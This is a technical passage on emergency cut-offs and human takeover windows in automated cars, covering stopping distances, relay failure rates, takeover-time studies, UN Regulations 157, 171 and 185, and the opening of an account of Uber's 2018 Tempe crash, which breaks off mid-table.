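At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with 0.35 seconds of delay and 7 m/s² of braking, the car travels about 4.9 metres before braking and 13.8 metres while braking, just under 19 metres in all. At 100 km/h the two distances are 9.7 and 55 metres. Delay accounts for a quarter of the total distance at the lower speed but 15 per cent at the higher one, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

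Regulation 13-H has a limit of the same form. The stopping distance may not exceed 0.1v + 0.0060v² metres, with v in km/h, which corresponds to a delay of 0.36 seconds and a deceleration of 6.43 m/s². From 50 km/h, the limit is 20 metres. The test starts when the driver operates the brake, so a designer who uses this limit has to add the 46 milliseconds for detection, filtering, logic and relay release, which is about 0.6 metres at 50 km/h.

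The choice of brake affects stopping distance far more than those milliseconds do. The regulation requires a deceleration of only 2.44 m/s² from the secondary braking system, which must still stop the car if the main one fails. At that rate, and with the same 0.35-second delay, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 44 metres to stop. If a cut-off leaves the car with only its secondary brakes, improving the electronics cannot make up for the extra distance.

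The formula also assumes that the car holds its speed during the delay. If the fault makes the car accelerate at 3 m/s² for half a second before the cut-off removes propulsion, it travels about 4 metres farther before stopping than if it had held its speed.

### How much time there is

Detection and reaction must both fit inside the *fault-tolerant time interval*, which ISO 26262 defines as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024, *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*). The interval also determines how often the system has to check itself, because a check that runs once a second may not catch a fault that can cause a crash in half a second. Texas Instruments (2024) instructs designers who use one of its microcontroller families to match the frequency of each check to the interval.

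Suppose the computer freezes when a pedestrian is 25 metres ahead. The car needs 13.8 metres to brake from 50 km/h, so it has 11.2 metres, or 0.81 seconds, before full braking must begin. A delay of 0.35 seconds is well within that limit. If the pedestrian is 18 metres ahead, only 0.30 seconds are available, and with the same delay the car hits them at about 11 km/h.

The limit therefore changes with the traffic. *The Safety Shell* (2023) describes a system that keeps recalculating a "last safe intervention time", which is how long the vehicle can follow its planned path before it has to begin an emergency response. In the first version, that response is emergency braking along that path. A hardware cut-off with fixed delays can't adapt, so its designer has to choose the worst situation it should handle.

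Jones and colleagues point out that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs, but usually decide subjectively when the hazard begins. They propose calculating a hazard score from 0 to 100 from inputs such as distance, relative speed and visibility. The interval runs from the fault until the score crosses a threshold, and the shortest interval found for each hazard becomes the limit. This makes the measurement repeatable, although someone still has to choose the threshold. *Leveraging Risk Tolerances and Simple Kinematics to Quantify Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2021) uses simple equations of motion to calculate the interval for lorries.

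The designer then has to divide the interval among the parts. ISO 26262 calls for this but gives very little guidance on how, according to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019). Subtracting the brakes' share first makes sense because the designer of a cut-off can rarely change the brakes. In the 25-metre example, this leaves about half a second for the other parts.

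### Steering faults

A car can leave its lane before the brakes reach full force. In *Safety Design of Steering Systems for Autonomous Driving*, Kaihara, Kimura and colleagues (2020) calculated how soon a car leaves its lane when automatic steering fails in a bend. They assumed that the front wheels straighten and the car continues straight until its front corner touches the lane marking.

| Bend and speed | Time to the line, calculated | Time to the line, simulated | Time left to restore steering |
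|---|---|---|---|
| 380 m radius, 100 km/h | 0.99 s | 1.08 s | 0.49 s |
| 230 m radius, 80 km/h | 0.91 s | 1.06 s | 0.41 s |
| 88 m radius, 50 km/h | 0.74 s | 1.03 s | 0.24 s |

The last column is the calculated time minus the half second the team allowed for the car to settle after steering returns. The least time is available at the lowest speed, because the bend is much tighter and the lane slightly narrower, so a designer who checked only the top speed would miss the worst case.

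The simulated times are longer because the wheels take a moment to straighten, so the simple calculation is conservative. In a 15-metre turn at 20 km/h, the calculation gave 0.59 seconds and the simulator gave 1.23 seconds, so the calculation is too crude for low speeds.

Kaihara and colleagues restored the steering with a second controller that runs the same calculations in step with the first. It took over within 10 milliseconds of a simulated failure, and the car kept to its path in the simulator and on the road.

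Opening a cut-off can cause the same emergency. If the relay removes power from the steering actuator in the 88-metre bend, another system has to take over the steering within 240 milliseconds, because a driver can't react that quickly. A faster relay doesn't help, because the car starts to run wide as soon as the steering loses power.

The computer may also steer by the wrong amount. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, derive the sideways drift from a constant steering error:

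y = v²T²Δδ/2L

Here T is how long the error lasts, Δδ is the error in the front wheels' angle in radians, and L is the distance between the axles. The Tesla Model 3 in their simulations has axles 3.0 metres apart and 67 centimetres to spare on each side of a 3.5-metre lane. With an error of one degree, it reaches the lane line after 1.7 seconds at 32 km/h, the speed they simulated, and after 0.55 seconds at 100 km/h. The formula ignores tyre slip, so it is only approximate at the higher speed.

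Starting to correct the error before the car reaches the line may still be too late, because the car is already moving sideways. *VLM-CASE* (2026) adapts the stopping-distance formula to sideways drift: the drift is the sideways speed times the response time, plus the sideways speed squared over twice the available sideways deceleration. The deceleration available from the grip not used for braking is √((μg)² − a²), where μ is the coefficient of friction, g is 9.8 m/s² and a is the braking deceleration. On a road with μ = 0.8, about 7.8 m/s² is available without braking, but only 3.5 m/s² when the car brakes at 7 m/s².

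For the one-degree error at 100 km/h, combining the two formulas gives a limit of 0.44 seconds to begin the correction without braking and 0.36 seconds with hard braking. Hard braking therefore makes this fault more difficult to correct. If the cut-off only straightens the wheels, the car keeps drifting because it still points towards the edge of the lane.

Detection may take most of the time in this case, because a watchdog cannot detect a wrong command that arrives on time. An independent monitor has to compare the car's movement with the lane, and by the time the difference is clear, the car has already used up part of the 67 centimetres. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) reports that in simulated attacks on automatic lane centring, safety mechanisms prevented at most 53 per cent of the accidents, partly because there was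 little time for sideways corrections.

### Failure rates and relay wear

A dangerous failure is one that leaves the cut-off unable to act, and the *dangerous failure rate* is the average number of such failures per hour of operation. At a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one failure in ten million hours, about one relay in 1,100 fails dangerously in a year of continuous use. The rate does not mean that a relay lasts for 1,100 years.

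To find the failure rate of a whole channel, engineers list how each part can fail and add up the rates of the dangerous failures, or use a *fault tree* to trace which combinations of failures would disable the system. Kabir and colleagues describe both methods as usual practice under ISO 26262.

Wen and Tan estimated 61 and 1 failures per billion hours for the two processors in their emergency stop. Nearly all of the 61 are transient faults, which do not permanently damage the hardware. These figures leave out the button, the wiring and the relay. Under the machine-safety standard ISO 13849, designers can claim a mean of at most 100 years between dangerous failures for a single channel, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour. This limit is sensible because a very low calculated rate often means that someone has left parts out.

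Relays wear out with use, so their rate depends on how often they switch. Manufacturers give a *B10d* value, the number of operations by which 10 per cent of the relays have failed dangerously. The approximate failure rate is

λ = 0.1 × operations per hour / B10d

ISO 13849 lists typical values of 400,000 operations for a relay that switches its maximum load and 20 million for one that switches a small load. At 20 operations a day, these correspond to failure rates of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. A relay in the command line therefore fails about 50 times less often than one that interrupts motor current. The round figure of 10⁻⁷ per hour is reasonable for a complete channel if its wiring and connectors are good.

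### Hidden faults and test intervals

*Diagnostic coverage* is the share of the dangerous failure rate that automatic checks detect. If a channel fails dangerously at 10⁻⁷ per hour and its checks have 90 per cent coverage, undetected dangerous failures occur at 10⁻⁸ per hour.

Wen and Tan calculated coverage of 96 and 93 per cent for their two channels, using typical values from the standard. Each result is the average of separate figures for the inputs, logic and outputs. They used 99 per cent for the outputs, although nothing in the prototype checks whether an output has switched. If the outputs were counted as zero, the averages would fall to 63 and 60 per cent, below the team's target of 90.

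Altby and Majdandzic (2014), in *Design and implementation of a fault-tolerant drive-by-wire system*, explain how ISO 26262 classifies a fault that is dangerous only in combination with another. The fault is detected if a safety mechanism finds it, perceived if the driver notices it, and *latent* if neither happens. A welded relay is a typical latent fault. Engineers normally have to consider combinations of two independent faults, and larger combinations only where relevant.

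Regular testing limits how long a latent fault can last. If a test every T hours finds every fault, a fault stays hidden for T/2 hours on average. The chance that the cut-off is out of action at a random moment is then about λT/2, where λ is the fault rate. If λ is 10⁻⁷ per hour, testing every 1,000 hours makes this chance one in 20,000. Testing before each day's driving, about every 10 hours, makes it one in two million. The daily test adds one relay operation a day, which causes little extra wear compared with 20 operations a day.

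ISO 26262 sets three hardware targets, which depend on the safety level (ASIL):

| Safety level | Single-fault coverage | Latent-fault coverage | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | At least 90% | At least 60% | Below 10⁻⁷ |
| C | At least 97% | At least 80% | Below 10⁻⁷ |
| D | At least 99% | At least 90% | Below 10⁻⁸ |

Single-fault coverage is the share of the hardware's failure rate that comes from faults that cannot cause the hazard by themselves, either because they are harmless alone or because a safety mechanism controls them. Latent-fault coverage is the share of that portion that comes from faults that do not stay hidden. The hourly limit applies to all the hardware that could cause a given hazard, so the cut-off can account for only part of it. The calculation should reflect that losing the cut-off is usually harmful only if the driving computer also fails.

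### Why a second relay helps only so much

Suppose the cut-off has two channels, either of which can stop the computer's commands. Each has a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour and is tested every 1,000 hours.

If the failures are independent, each channel has a 10⁻⁴ chance of failing between tests, and the chance that both fail is 10⁻⁸. Dividing by the 1,000 hours between tests gives a failure rate of 10⁻¹¹ per hour, which is 10,000 times lower than that of a single channel.

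Suppose that 5 per cent of each channel's failures are *common-cause failures*, in which one event, such as water in a shared connector, disables both channels. These occur at a rate of 0.05 × 10⁻⁷, or 5 × 10⁻⁹, per hour. That is 500 times the rate at which both channels fail independently, so adding the second channel reduces the cut-off's failure rate only by a factor of 20.

A third identical relay would reduce the independent failure rate to about 10⁻¹⁵ per hour, but the total would stay at 5 × 10⁻⁹. If different types of switch and separate wiring reduced the common-cause share to 1 per cent, the total for two channels would fall to 10⁻⁹.

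The 5 per cent is an assumption, and measuring the true share would take far more failures than most designs produce. ISO 13849 instead uses a checklist that awards points for measures such as separation and diversity, and it requires at least 65. Wen and Tan gave their design 80, but 25 of those points were for protection against electromagnetic interference, which they planned for a deployed version and had not tested on the prototype. Without those points, the design scores 55, which is below the minimum.

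Frequent testing shortens the time common-cause failures stay hidden, though it doesn't prevent them. With tests every 1,000 hours, the pair has a 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ chance of being out of action at a random moment. A single channel tested every 10 hours has a 5 × 10⁻⁷ chance, five times lower. The designer should therefore automate the relay test before adding more relays.

### Spurious trips and voting

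Every additional channel that can stop the car by itself can also stop it by mistake. A longer filter prevents some of these spurious trips, but the car travels further before the cut-off acts. At 50 km/h, waiting 100 milliseconds instead of 30 adds about a metre. A longer filter does not prevent a trip caused by a broken coil wire, because the break keeps the relay open.

The other remedy is *voting*, in which the circuit acts only when enough channels agree. In a one-of-two arrangement, either channel can stop the computer. In a two-of-three arrangement, two channels must agree, so the circuit tolerates one channel that fails in either direction. Altby and Majdandzic note that when two units disagree, the system can detect that one is wrong but not which one. With three, it can follow the majority.

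Suppose each channel trips spuriously at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, 5 per cent of these trips have a common cause, and someone repairs a tripped channel within 10 hours. The dangerous failure rates and the 1,000-hour tests stay the same. The table shows the yearly results for 2,000 vehicles that each drive 5,000 hours a year, or ten million hours in all.

| Arrangement | Cut-offs lost per year | Spurious trips per year |
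|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 | 10 |
| Two channels, either can stop the car | 0.05 | 20 |
| Two channels, both must agree | 2 | 0.5 |
| Three channels, two must agree | 0.05 | 0.5 |

A rate of one in a million hours gives this fleet ten unexplained stops a year, though any one car would rarely have one. At the same rate per relay, the 12-relay chain in Uber's patent would produce about 120 stops a year.

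Losing a cut-off causes harm only if the vehicle then needs it. Suppose a driving computer needs stopping once every 100,000 hours, which is 100 times a year across the fleet. A single channel would miss one of these stops every 200 years, and the one-of-two pair would miss one every 4,000 years. But the pair causes about ten more spurious trips a year, or roughly 2,000 for every missed stop it prevents.

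Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a trip does. In a test car with an attentive driver, a trip gives the driver control of a working car, and 2,000 handovers may well be better than one runaway computer. In a driverless car that stops in a motorway lane, 2,000 needless stops could easily cause more harm than one missed stop. These results depend heavily on the assumed rates, and a single channel has no protection against a fault that its test cannot find.

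Two-of-three voting avoids most of the conflict, but it needs more parts. Altby and Majdandzic warn that extra components raise the overall failure rate and that a hardware voter adds complexity. In this fleet, three channels per vehicle would mean about 33 channel failures a year to find and repair, compared with 11 for one channel. The low trip rate also depends on those repairs, because while one channel is stuck open, a spurious trip in either of the other two stops the car.

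## Setting the length of a human decision window

A cut-off can start to slow a car in about a third of a second, but a person who has to look up, understand the scene and choose what to do takes several seconds. Before choosing the length of a decision window, the designer has to work out whether the car can safely wait that long.

### The longest wait the road allows

Suppose the car detects a fixed obstacle at distance d while travelling at speed v. If it waits w seconds for a person, it covers vw metres and then needs its normal stopping distance, vt + v²/2a, where t is the delay before braking and a is the deceleration. The total must not exceed d, so the longest wait is

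w = (d − v²/2a)/v − t

A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 7 m/s² stops in 13.8 metres. If the obstacle is 60 metres away, the car can travel 46.2 metres before braking must begin, which takes 3.3 seconds. Subtracting the same 0.35-second delay as before leaves a decision window of 3.0 seconds.

| Speed | Obstacle first seen at 60 m | At 150 m | At 250 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 3.0 s | 9.5 s | 16.7 s |
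| 80 km/h | 0.8 s | 4.8 s | 9.3 s |
| 100 km/h | None | 3.1 s | 6.7 s |
| 130 km/h | None | 1.2 s | 4.0 s |

Higher speed shortens the decision window for two reasons: the car reaches the obstacle sooner, and it needs more distance to brake. At 100 km/h, the car travels 278 metres during a ten-second wait and needs another 65 metres to stop. It would therefore have to identify the obstacle from 343 metres away, which is difficult for most car sensors if the obstacle is small or stationary.

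These figures are upper limits because they leave no gap between the stopped car and the obstacle. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the three-second window shrinks to 2.2 seconds. If the computer also takes half a second to identify what it has detected, 1.7 seconds remain.

Obstacles moving in the same direction as the car are easier, because the designer can use the difference in speed as v. If a car at 100 km/h is 60 metres behind a lorry doing 80 km/h, v is 20 km/h and the window is about ten seconds, as long as the lorry doesn't brake.

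The car can also lengthen the window by slowing down while it waits. For the car travelling at 100 km/h with an obstacle 150 metres away, braking gently at 2 m/s² from the start moves the last moment for hard braking from 3.1 to 5.3 seconds. At 50 km/h with 60 metres to go, gentle braking alone stops the car in 53 metres, so the person no longer has a deadline for preventing the collision. These benefits usually outweigh some needless slowing when the obstacle turns out to be a plastic bag, and a small risk from a driver following too closely.

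### How long people take

A driver who is reading when a chime sounds has to notice it, look up, find the hazard, check whether the next lane is free, choose between braking and steering, and move their hands and feet. Understanding the scene can take much longer than pressing a pedal, and a louder chime mostly speeds up noticing.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured how long drivers take to resume control when there is no urgency. They asked 26 people in a simulator to take over at intervals while travelling on a motorway at 70 mph (113 km/h). When the drivers had no other task, their median time was about 4.6 seconds, with a range of 2 to 26 seconds. When they were reading a magazine, the median rose to about 6.1 seconds, with a range of 3 to 21 seconds.

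The slowest response, 26 seconds, came from a driver who had nothing to read. No hazard was approaching, so that driver may have seen no reason to rush. The figure is a fair measure of how long people may take to respond to a non-urgent takeover request, but not of how fast they can respond.

*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies containing 520 average takeover times. These averages ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds, and their overall average was 2.7 seconds. Drivers responded much sooner in urgent situations. They also responded sooner when the warning included sound or vibration, and when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment. Holding a phone or tablet slowed them down.

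Practice is a reason to distrust the lower figures. A volunteer in a simulator may take control six times in an hour, while the owner of a reliable automated car may go months without a request to do so. The first response in an experiment is therefore the closest to real use, and averaging all the trials makes people look faster than they would be in real use.

### Touching the wheel and driving well

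Most takeover times are measured up to the first detectable use of the brakes or steering, which is a poor guide to whether the person is driving safely. In *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013), 32 people in a simulator responded to an obstacle either five or seven seconds ahead. Those with five seconds acted sooner but less well, checking their mirrors less and braking more. A designer looking only at reaction times would conclude that the shorter window was better.

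Drivers take even longer to regain steady steering. In *Transition to Manual*, a simulator study by Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after the automation switched off to stabilise their position in the lane. They controlled the car better when the automation switched off at a regular interval than when it switched off because they had looked away from the road.

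A car can give a human 40 seconds to take over before a motorway exit that is already on the map, but not before an obstacle. A joint report by the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales discusses requiring a takeover request to allow enough time to gain awareness of the situation. The time needed to gain awareness is a better target than the time to the first touch of the wheel, but it is much harder to measure.

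If the cut-off relay opens when the driver first touches the wheel, the driver has to take over all the driving when they are least able to do it. Unless the computer is faulty, it should reduce its steering gradually as the driver takes over, and the relay should open afterwards.

Vetoing an action is easier than taking over the driving, because pressing "cancel" requires no steering. The person still has to understand what they are cancelling, so a two-second veto window may be enough for someone already watching the road but is nearly useless to someone who is reading.

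### Why the average is the wrong number

If a window is only as long as the average takeover time, a large share of drivers will miss it. Takeover times cannot fall below zero, but some drivers take twenty seconds, so the distribution has a long upper tail.

Suppose that response times follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for data with such a tail. Give it a median of 6 seconds, close to the result for Eriksson and Stanton's readers, and a spread of 0.4 on the logarithmic scale, which is an assumption. The results are:

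| Window | Drivers who miss it |
|---|---|
| 6.5 s (the average) | 42% |
| 10 s | 10% |
| 11.6 s | 5% |
| 15.2 s | 1% |

A fleet that makes 10,000 requests a month with a ten-second window would get no timely response to about 1,000 of them. Lengthening the window from 11.6 to 15.2 seconds lets only four more drivers in a hundred respond in time, and a car at 100 km/h travels another 100 metres in those extra seconds.

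Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a longer average response time also had a wider spread, so adding the same margin to every average doesn't work. A three-second margin that covers nearly everyone watching the road will leave out many of those holding a tablet. The designer needs to know how long the slowest responses take in the least attentive state the car permits, and 26 volunteers are too few to estimate the slowest 1 per cent.

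The acceptable miss rate depends on what the car does after a miss. A rate of 10 per cent is mainly a nuisance to passengers if the car stops gently on a hard shoulder, but even 1 per cent is far too high if it pulls out into oncoming traffic.

### Ten seconds under Regulation 157

United Nations Regulation No. 157 gives the clearest example of a takeover window with fixed times. It covers Level 3 lane keeping on roads that separate opposing traffic and exclude pedestrians and cyclists. The current series of amendments entered into force on 4 January 2023, and its sequence is:

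1. The car issues a transition demand, with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. Any film or game on the car's own screens stops.
2. Within 4 seconds, the warning becomes stronger and, unless the car is stationary, includes something the driver can feel. It stays that way until the demand ends.
3. If the driver has not taken over, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand began. It switches on the hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s².
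4. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off. The car may not move again without manual input, and the driver cannot reactivate the system until they have restarted the car.

The ten seconds are a minimum, so a manufacturer may allow longer. The car keeps driving throughout and may slow down, but it is normally not allowed to stop. After a severe failure of the system or the vehicle, it may start the minimum risk manoeuvre at once.

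The driver can end the demand to take over by steering firmly enough to override the system, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. Taking hold of the wheel alone counts only if the car also confirms, from the driver's eye direction or head movement, that the driver is attentive. This check helps distinguish a driver who is ready from one who is only touching the wheel, though a glance at the road is still weak evidence that the driver has understood the situation.

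For an event known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking to a stop at 4 m/s². The demand must therefore start at least 524 metres before the event.

The window does not apply to a stationary car that appears 150 metres ahead. The system must be able to stop before a blockage in its lane from any speed at which it operates, and it must brake as hard as necessary when a collision is imminent. Without these requirements, the car could reach the obstacle before the ten seconds were up. The window gives the driver time to take over, and the system remains responsible for the driving until then.

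The car must also check that the driver is present and available. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt, the car issues a transition demand. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, within the past 30 seconds. If the driver is deemed unavailable, the car gives a warning, which can last at most 15 seconds before the car must issue a transition demand.

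These limits add up. If a driver loses consciousness just after passing both checks, the car may take 30 seconds to detect this, warn for 15 and then wait 10 more. At 130 km/h, it covers almost 2 kilometres before the minimum risk manoeuvre begins. This delay is acceptable as long as the computer is driving well, but it would be dangerous if the same fault had affected the computer, which is why the exception for severe failures matters.

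### Hands, eyes and direct control under Regulation 171

At Level 2 the driver is supposed to be driving already, so the warnings in UNECE's Regulation No. 171 are reminders to supervise. Its original text entered into force on 22 September 2024 and has three kinds of warning:

- **Hands-on request.** Above 10 km/h, the car must show this after the driver's hands have been off the wheel for 5 seconds. It may wait up to 5 seconds longer if it can confirm that the driver is looking at the road. If the hands stay off, it must add a sound or vibration within another 10 seconds.
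- **Eyes-on request.** This must come once the driver has looked away for 5 seconds. It normally combines a visual signal with a sound or vibration, since the driver is looking elsewhere.
- **Direct control alert.** This instructs the driver to take over the steering immediately, or both steering and speed, without assistance. It ends only when they have done so.

The car may skip stages or start with the most urgent one. If the driver doesn't respond to the escalating warnings, the car must treat the driver as unavailable and stop safely. Cars that can change lanes after the driver confirms must also be able to change lanes during such a stop on a motorway, to reach a slower lane or the emergency lane when it is safe.

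These times are long compared with the windows the first formula gives. A driver watching the road may have their hands off the wheel for 20 seconds before the car has to make a sound, and at 100 km/h the car travels 556 metres in that time. More seriously, a driver can look away for 5 seconds before the eyes-on request begins. At 50 km/h, the whole window for an obstacle 60 metres away lasts 3 seconds, so it can open and close before the car warns the driver to look at the road.

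The regulation lets the manufacturer treat the driver as visually engaged again once the driver looks back for a suitable length of time, which may be as short as 0.2 seconds. That is long enough to see that a van is there but probably not to judge whether it is moving. Manufacturers must also have a strategy for drivers who repeatedly look away.

Regulation 171 also contains a consent window. When the car proposes a manoeuvre, it must show the proposal visually and give the driver enough time to confirm it. The regulation doesn't specify how long that is, and the manufacturer must justify its choice to the approval authority. The manoeuvre does not start if the driver does not confirm it or if the car is warning them for inattention. After the driver confirms, the car must check that the path is still clear and the reason for the manoeuvre still exists. This last check is worth including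 in any consent window, because traffic can change within seconds of the driver's approval.

The UN's expert group on automated vehicles has been relaxing these rules. According to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, the group approved a draft second series of amendments and sent it for a vote in June 2026. Norway welcomed the better driver monitoring but objected that hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the system brought driver assistance too close to automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes a separate proposal from April to allow cars to omit hands-on requests at up to 130 km/h on motorway-like roads.

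According to the European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door to risky* (2026), the draft UN rules would let cars overtake without the driver's explicit confirmation. This would in effect replace a consent window, in which the car stays in its lane if the driver doesn't respond, with a veto window, in which it pulls out unless the driver stops it.

### Handover in the regulation of June 2026

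The UN's vehicle forum adopted the rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The type-approval version, Regulation No. 185, can enter into force no earlier than the end of January 2027, when the objection period given in the UN notice ends.

| Regulation | Status in early December 2026 | If the person does not respond |
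|---|---|---|
| No. 157, Level 3 lane keeping | In force | Minimum risk manoeuvre, normally after at least 10 s |
| No. 171, Level 2 assistance | In force, with amendments under way | Proposed manoeuvre lapses; continued inattention leads to a safe stop |
| No. 185, automated driving systems | Adopted by the forum, not in force | Automatic fallback to a "mitigated risk condition" |

AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an overview by a vehicle-security company, explains that under the new rules some automated features need a *fallback user* and others do not. A fallback user is a person who can resume driving on request. The car must verify that this person is ready before it transfers control. If nobody is available or the person fails to respond, the car must bring itself to the mitigated risk condition, this regulation's term for a minimal risk condition.

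Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), written before the vote, cites disabling the manual controls during automated driving as an example of a safeguard against misuse. This would stop a child from grabbing the wheel, but it would also prevent a fallback user from responding until something restores the controls. If only the driving computer can restore them, a frozen computer locks the user out for the whole window, so the relay that removes the computer's commands should also restore the controls.

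Some governments already consider the handover rules too vague. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises changes that Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC proposed in September and October. They address a *deactivation procedure*, the process by which the system gives up control, and they show where the adopted wording leaves room for interpretation:

- **When the clock starts.** The text does not clearly define the start of a deactivation that the system initiates. Under the proposal, an early notice to get ready would not count as the start, so it would not use up any of the window.
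- **Who counts as "suitably engaged".** The sponsors want to replace contact with the steering wheel with being in a position to operate the controls. The person would also have to look at the relevant parts of the scene and respond appropriately.
- **How control changes hands.** The system would reduce its steering and braking gradually as the person took over. It could increase them again if the car responded unsafely.
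- **What happens at the end.** If the person were not suitably engaged when the available time ran out, the car would end the procedure and fall back to a mitigated risk condition. If the person had asked for control in the first place, it could simply go on driving.
- **When to skip the window.** If there were too little time for a safe handover, a car with a fallback user would go straight to the mitigated risk condition.

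The last proposal makes sense because if there are only 3 seconds to act and the person needs 10, asking them only uses up braking distance. The proposals also refer to "the time available", whereas Regulation 157 sets a fixed minimum of 10 seconds. A variable window suits a vehicle that drives on both city streets and motorways, but it depends on the car's estimate of how much time there is.

None of these changes is law. The working group has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a separate guidance document on interpreting the new rules could be adopted in March 2027. Manufacturers seeking approval before then will have to justify their own handover times.

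### What the car does when time runs out

The *timeout default* is what the car does if the window ends without a response. It often matters more than the length of the window. Return to the car at 50 km/h, and suppose that the obstacle 60 metres ahead is a van blocking the lane. The car can brake behind the van or pull out around it, and the same three seconds have very different results:

| What the car asks | Type of window | If nobody responds |
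|---|---|---|
| May I pull out around the van? | Veto | It pulls out, even if it has missed an oncoming cyclist |
| May I pull out around the van? | Consent | It stays in its lane and brakes behind the van |
| May I brake? | Veto | It brakes at the last moment and stops just short |
| May I brake? | Consent | It hits the van at 50 km/h |
| Will you take over? | Takeover | It must start braking by itself within 3 seconds |

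As a general rule, if the person does not respond within the window, the vehicle should make the movement that does least harm with nobody watching. Here that is always braking, but on a motorway with fast traffic behind, it may be continuing to the next exit at reduced speed.

In the takeover case, a ten-second window is impossible because the car reaches the van in 4.3 seconds. The car can still ask the driver to take over, but it has to deal with the van in the meantime.

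The choice between veto and consent also depends on how often people respond and how well they judge. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposals to overtake are unsafe, and that people who respond approve every safe proposal and notice some of the unsafe ones.

| Person | Unsafe overtakes with a veto window | Unsafe overtakes with a consent window | Safe overtakes lost to the consent window |
|---|---|---|---|
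| Responds to 90%, notices 80% of unsafe ones | 2.8 | 1.8 | 99 |
| Responds to 50%, notices 80% | 6 | 1 | 495 |
| Responds to 90%, notices 20% | 8.2 | 7.2 | 99 |

For an attentive driver, the two windows are almost equally safe, and the veto window is far less annoying. When the driver often fails to respond, the consent window prevents five more unsafe overtakes than the veto window, but it also blocks half of the safe ones, which may lead the driver to approve everything without looking. The last row shows that a driver who approves out of habit provides little protection under either window.

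A designer can combine veto and consent by making the default depend on whether the driver is watching the road. If the car has confirmed this as the window opens, it can act unless the driver vetoes the action. Otherwise it asks for consent. The check has to be much quicker than Regulation 171's five seconds, or it will classify a driver who has just looked down at a phone as attentive.

The controller that carries out the default should also run its own timer, because the driving computer may never close the window if it freezes after opening it. The controller should carry out the default when its timer runs out or when it receives conflicting messages, such as a confirmation for a manoeuvre that the car has already abandoned.

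### Does a window give real control?

Critics object that decision windows give a person only nominal control. A driver with a button and a few seconds could in theory have prevented a crash, but nobody in that position would have, so the window mainly shifts the blame to the driver. ETSC makes this case against the amendments to Regulation 171, under which the car starts manoeuvres by itself while the driver keeps full legal responsibility. It argues that people become less attentive as systems improve, and that they are bad at supervising a machine for long periods.

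Defenders can reply that, besides giving the driver time to decide, today's cars track the driver's eyes, give increasingly strong warnings, prevent manoeuvres from starting when the driver is inattentive, and stop if nobody responds. This answers part of the objection. A driver who is asleep or absorbed in a film will trigger the warnings, and the car will stop if the driver has fainted.

A driver who is looking straight at the hazard is a harder case. The introduction to Regulation 171 acknowledges that monitoring systems cannot directly assess whether a driver is mentally engaged in driving, and ETSC makes the same point. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports a test-track study in which drivers supervised a highly reliable assistance system that then failed to respond to an obstacle in the lane, either a stationary car or a large bag. Reminders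 kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers hit the obstacle while looking at it. Many had expected the car to deal with it.

Longer windows would not have helped these drivers much, because they had seen the obstacle but did not realise they needed to act. Staged warnings would not have helped either, because the drivers were attentive by every measure the monitoring system uses. A specific message such as "Obstacle ahead, brake now" might have helped by correcting the false expectation, which a reminder to watch the road does not do. But the car can only give that message if it has detected the obstacle, in which case it can usually brake by itself.

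The objection is therefore strongest where the window is meant to catch the computer's own mistakes at high speed. It is much weaker where the car detects that it is approaching its limits, issues an early takeover request and can stop without help, as under Regulation 157. Safety then does not depend on the person's response, though a response makes the trip more convenient.

If 21 of 76 attentive drivers fail to prevent a collision, the driver reduces the number of collisions by a factor of about 3.6. By comparison, the single relay in the earlier example, tested every 1,000 hours, fails about once in every 20,000 times it is needed. The track experiment was small and its obstacle was meant to surprise people, so the true factor for a well-designed window could be higher. A safety case should not claim a factor much above 3.6 unless the manufacturer has tested its own window on drivers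 who did not expect to need it.

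## Delays before emergency braking

Emergency braking leaves almost no time for a decision window, but Uber's test cars had one in 2018. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, which Uber called *action suppression*. This gave the software time to rule out a false alarm and the operator time to take over, but the car gave no alert when the delay began. On the evening of 18 March that year, one of these cars killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona.

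### The last six seconds

The woman was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo XC90 under the control of Uber's driving computer, was travelling at just under the 45 mph (72 km/h) speed limit. NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the car's own data:

| Time before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Radar detects her about 107 metres ahead; the software classifies her as a vehicle |
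| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Lidar detects an unknown object, which the software assumes is stationary |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle, stationary |
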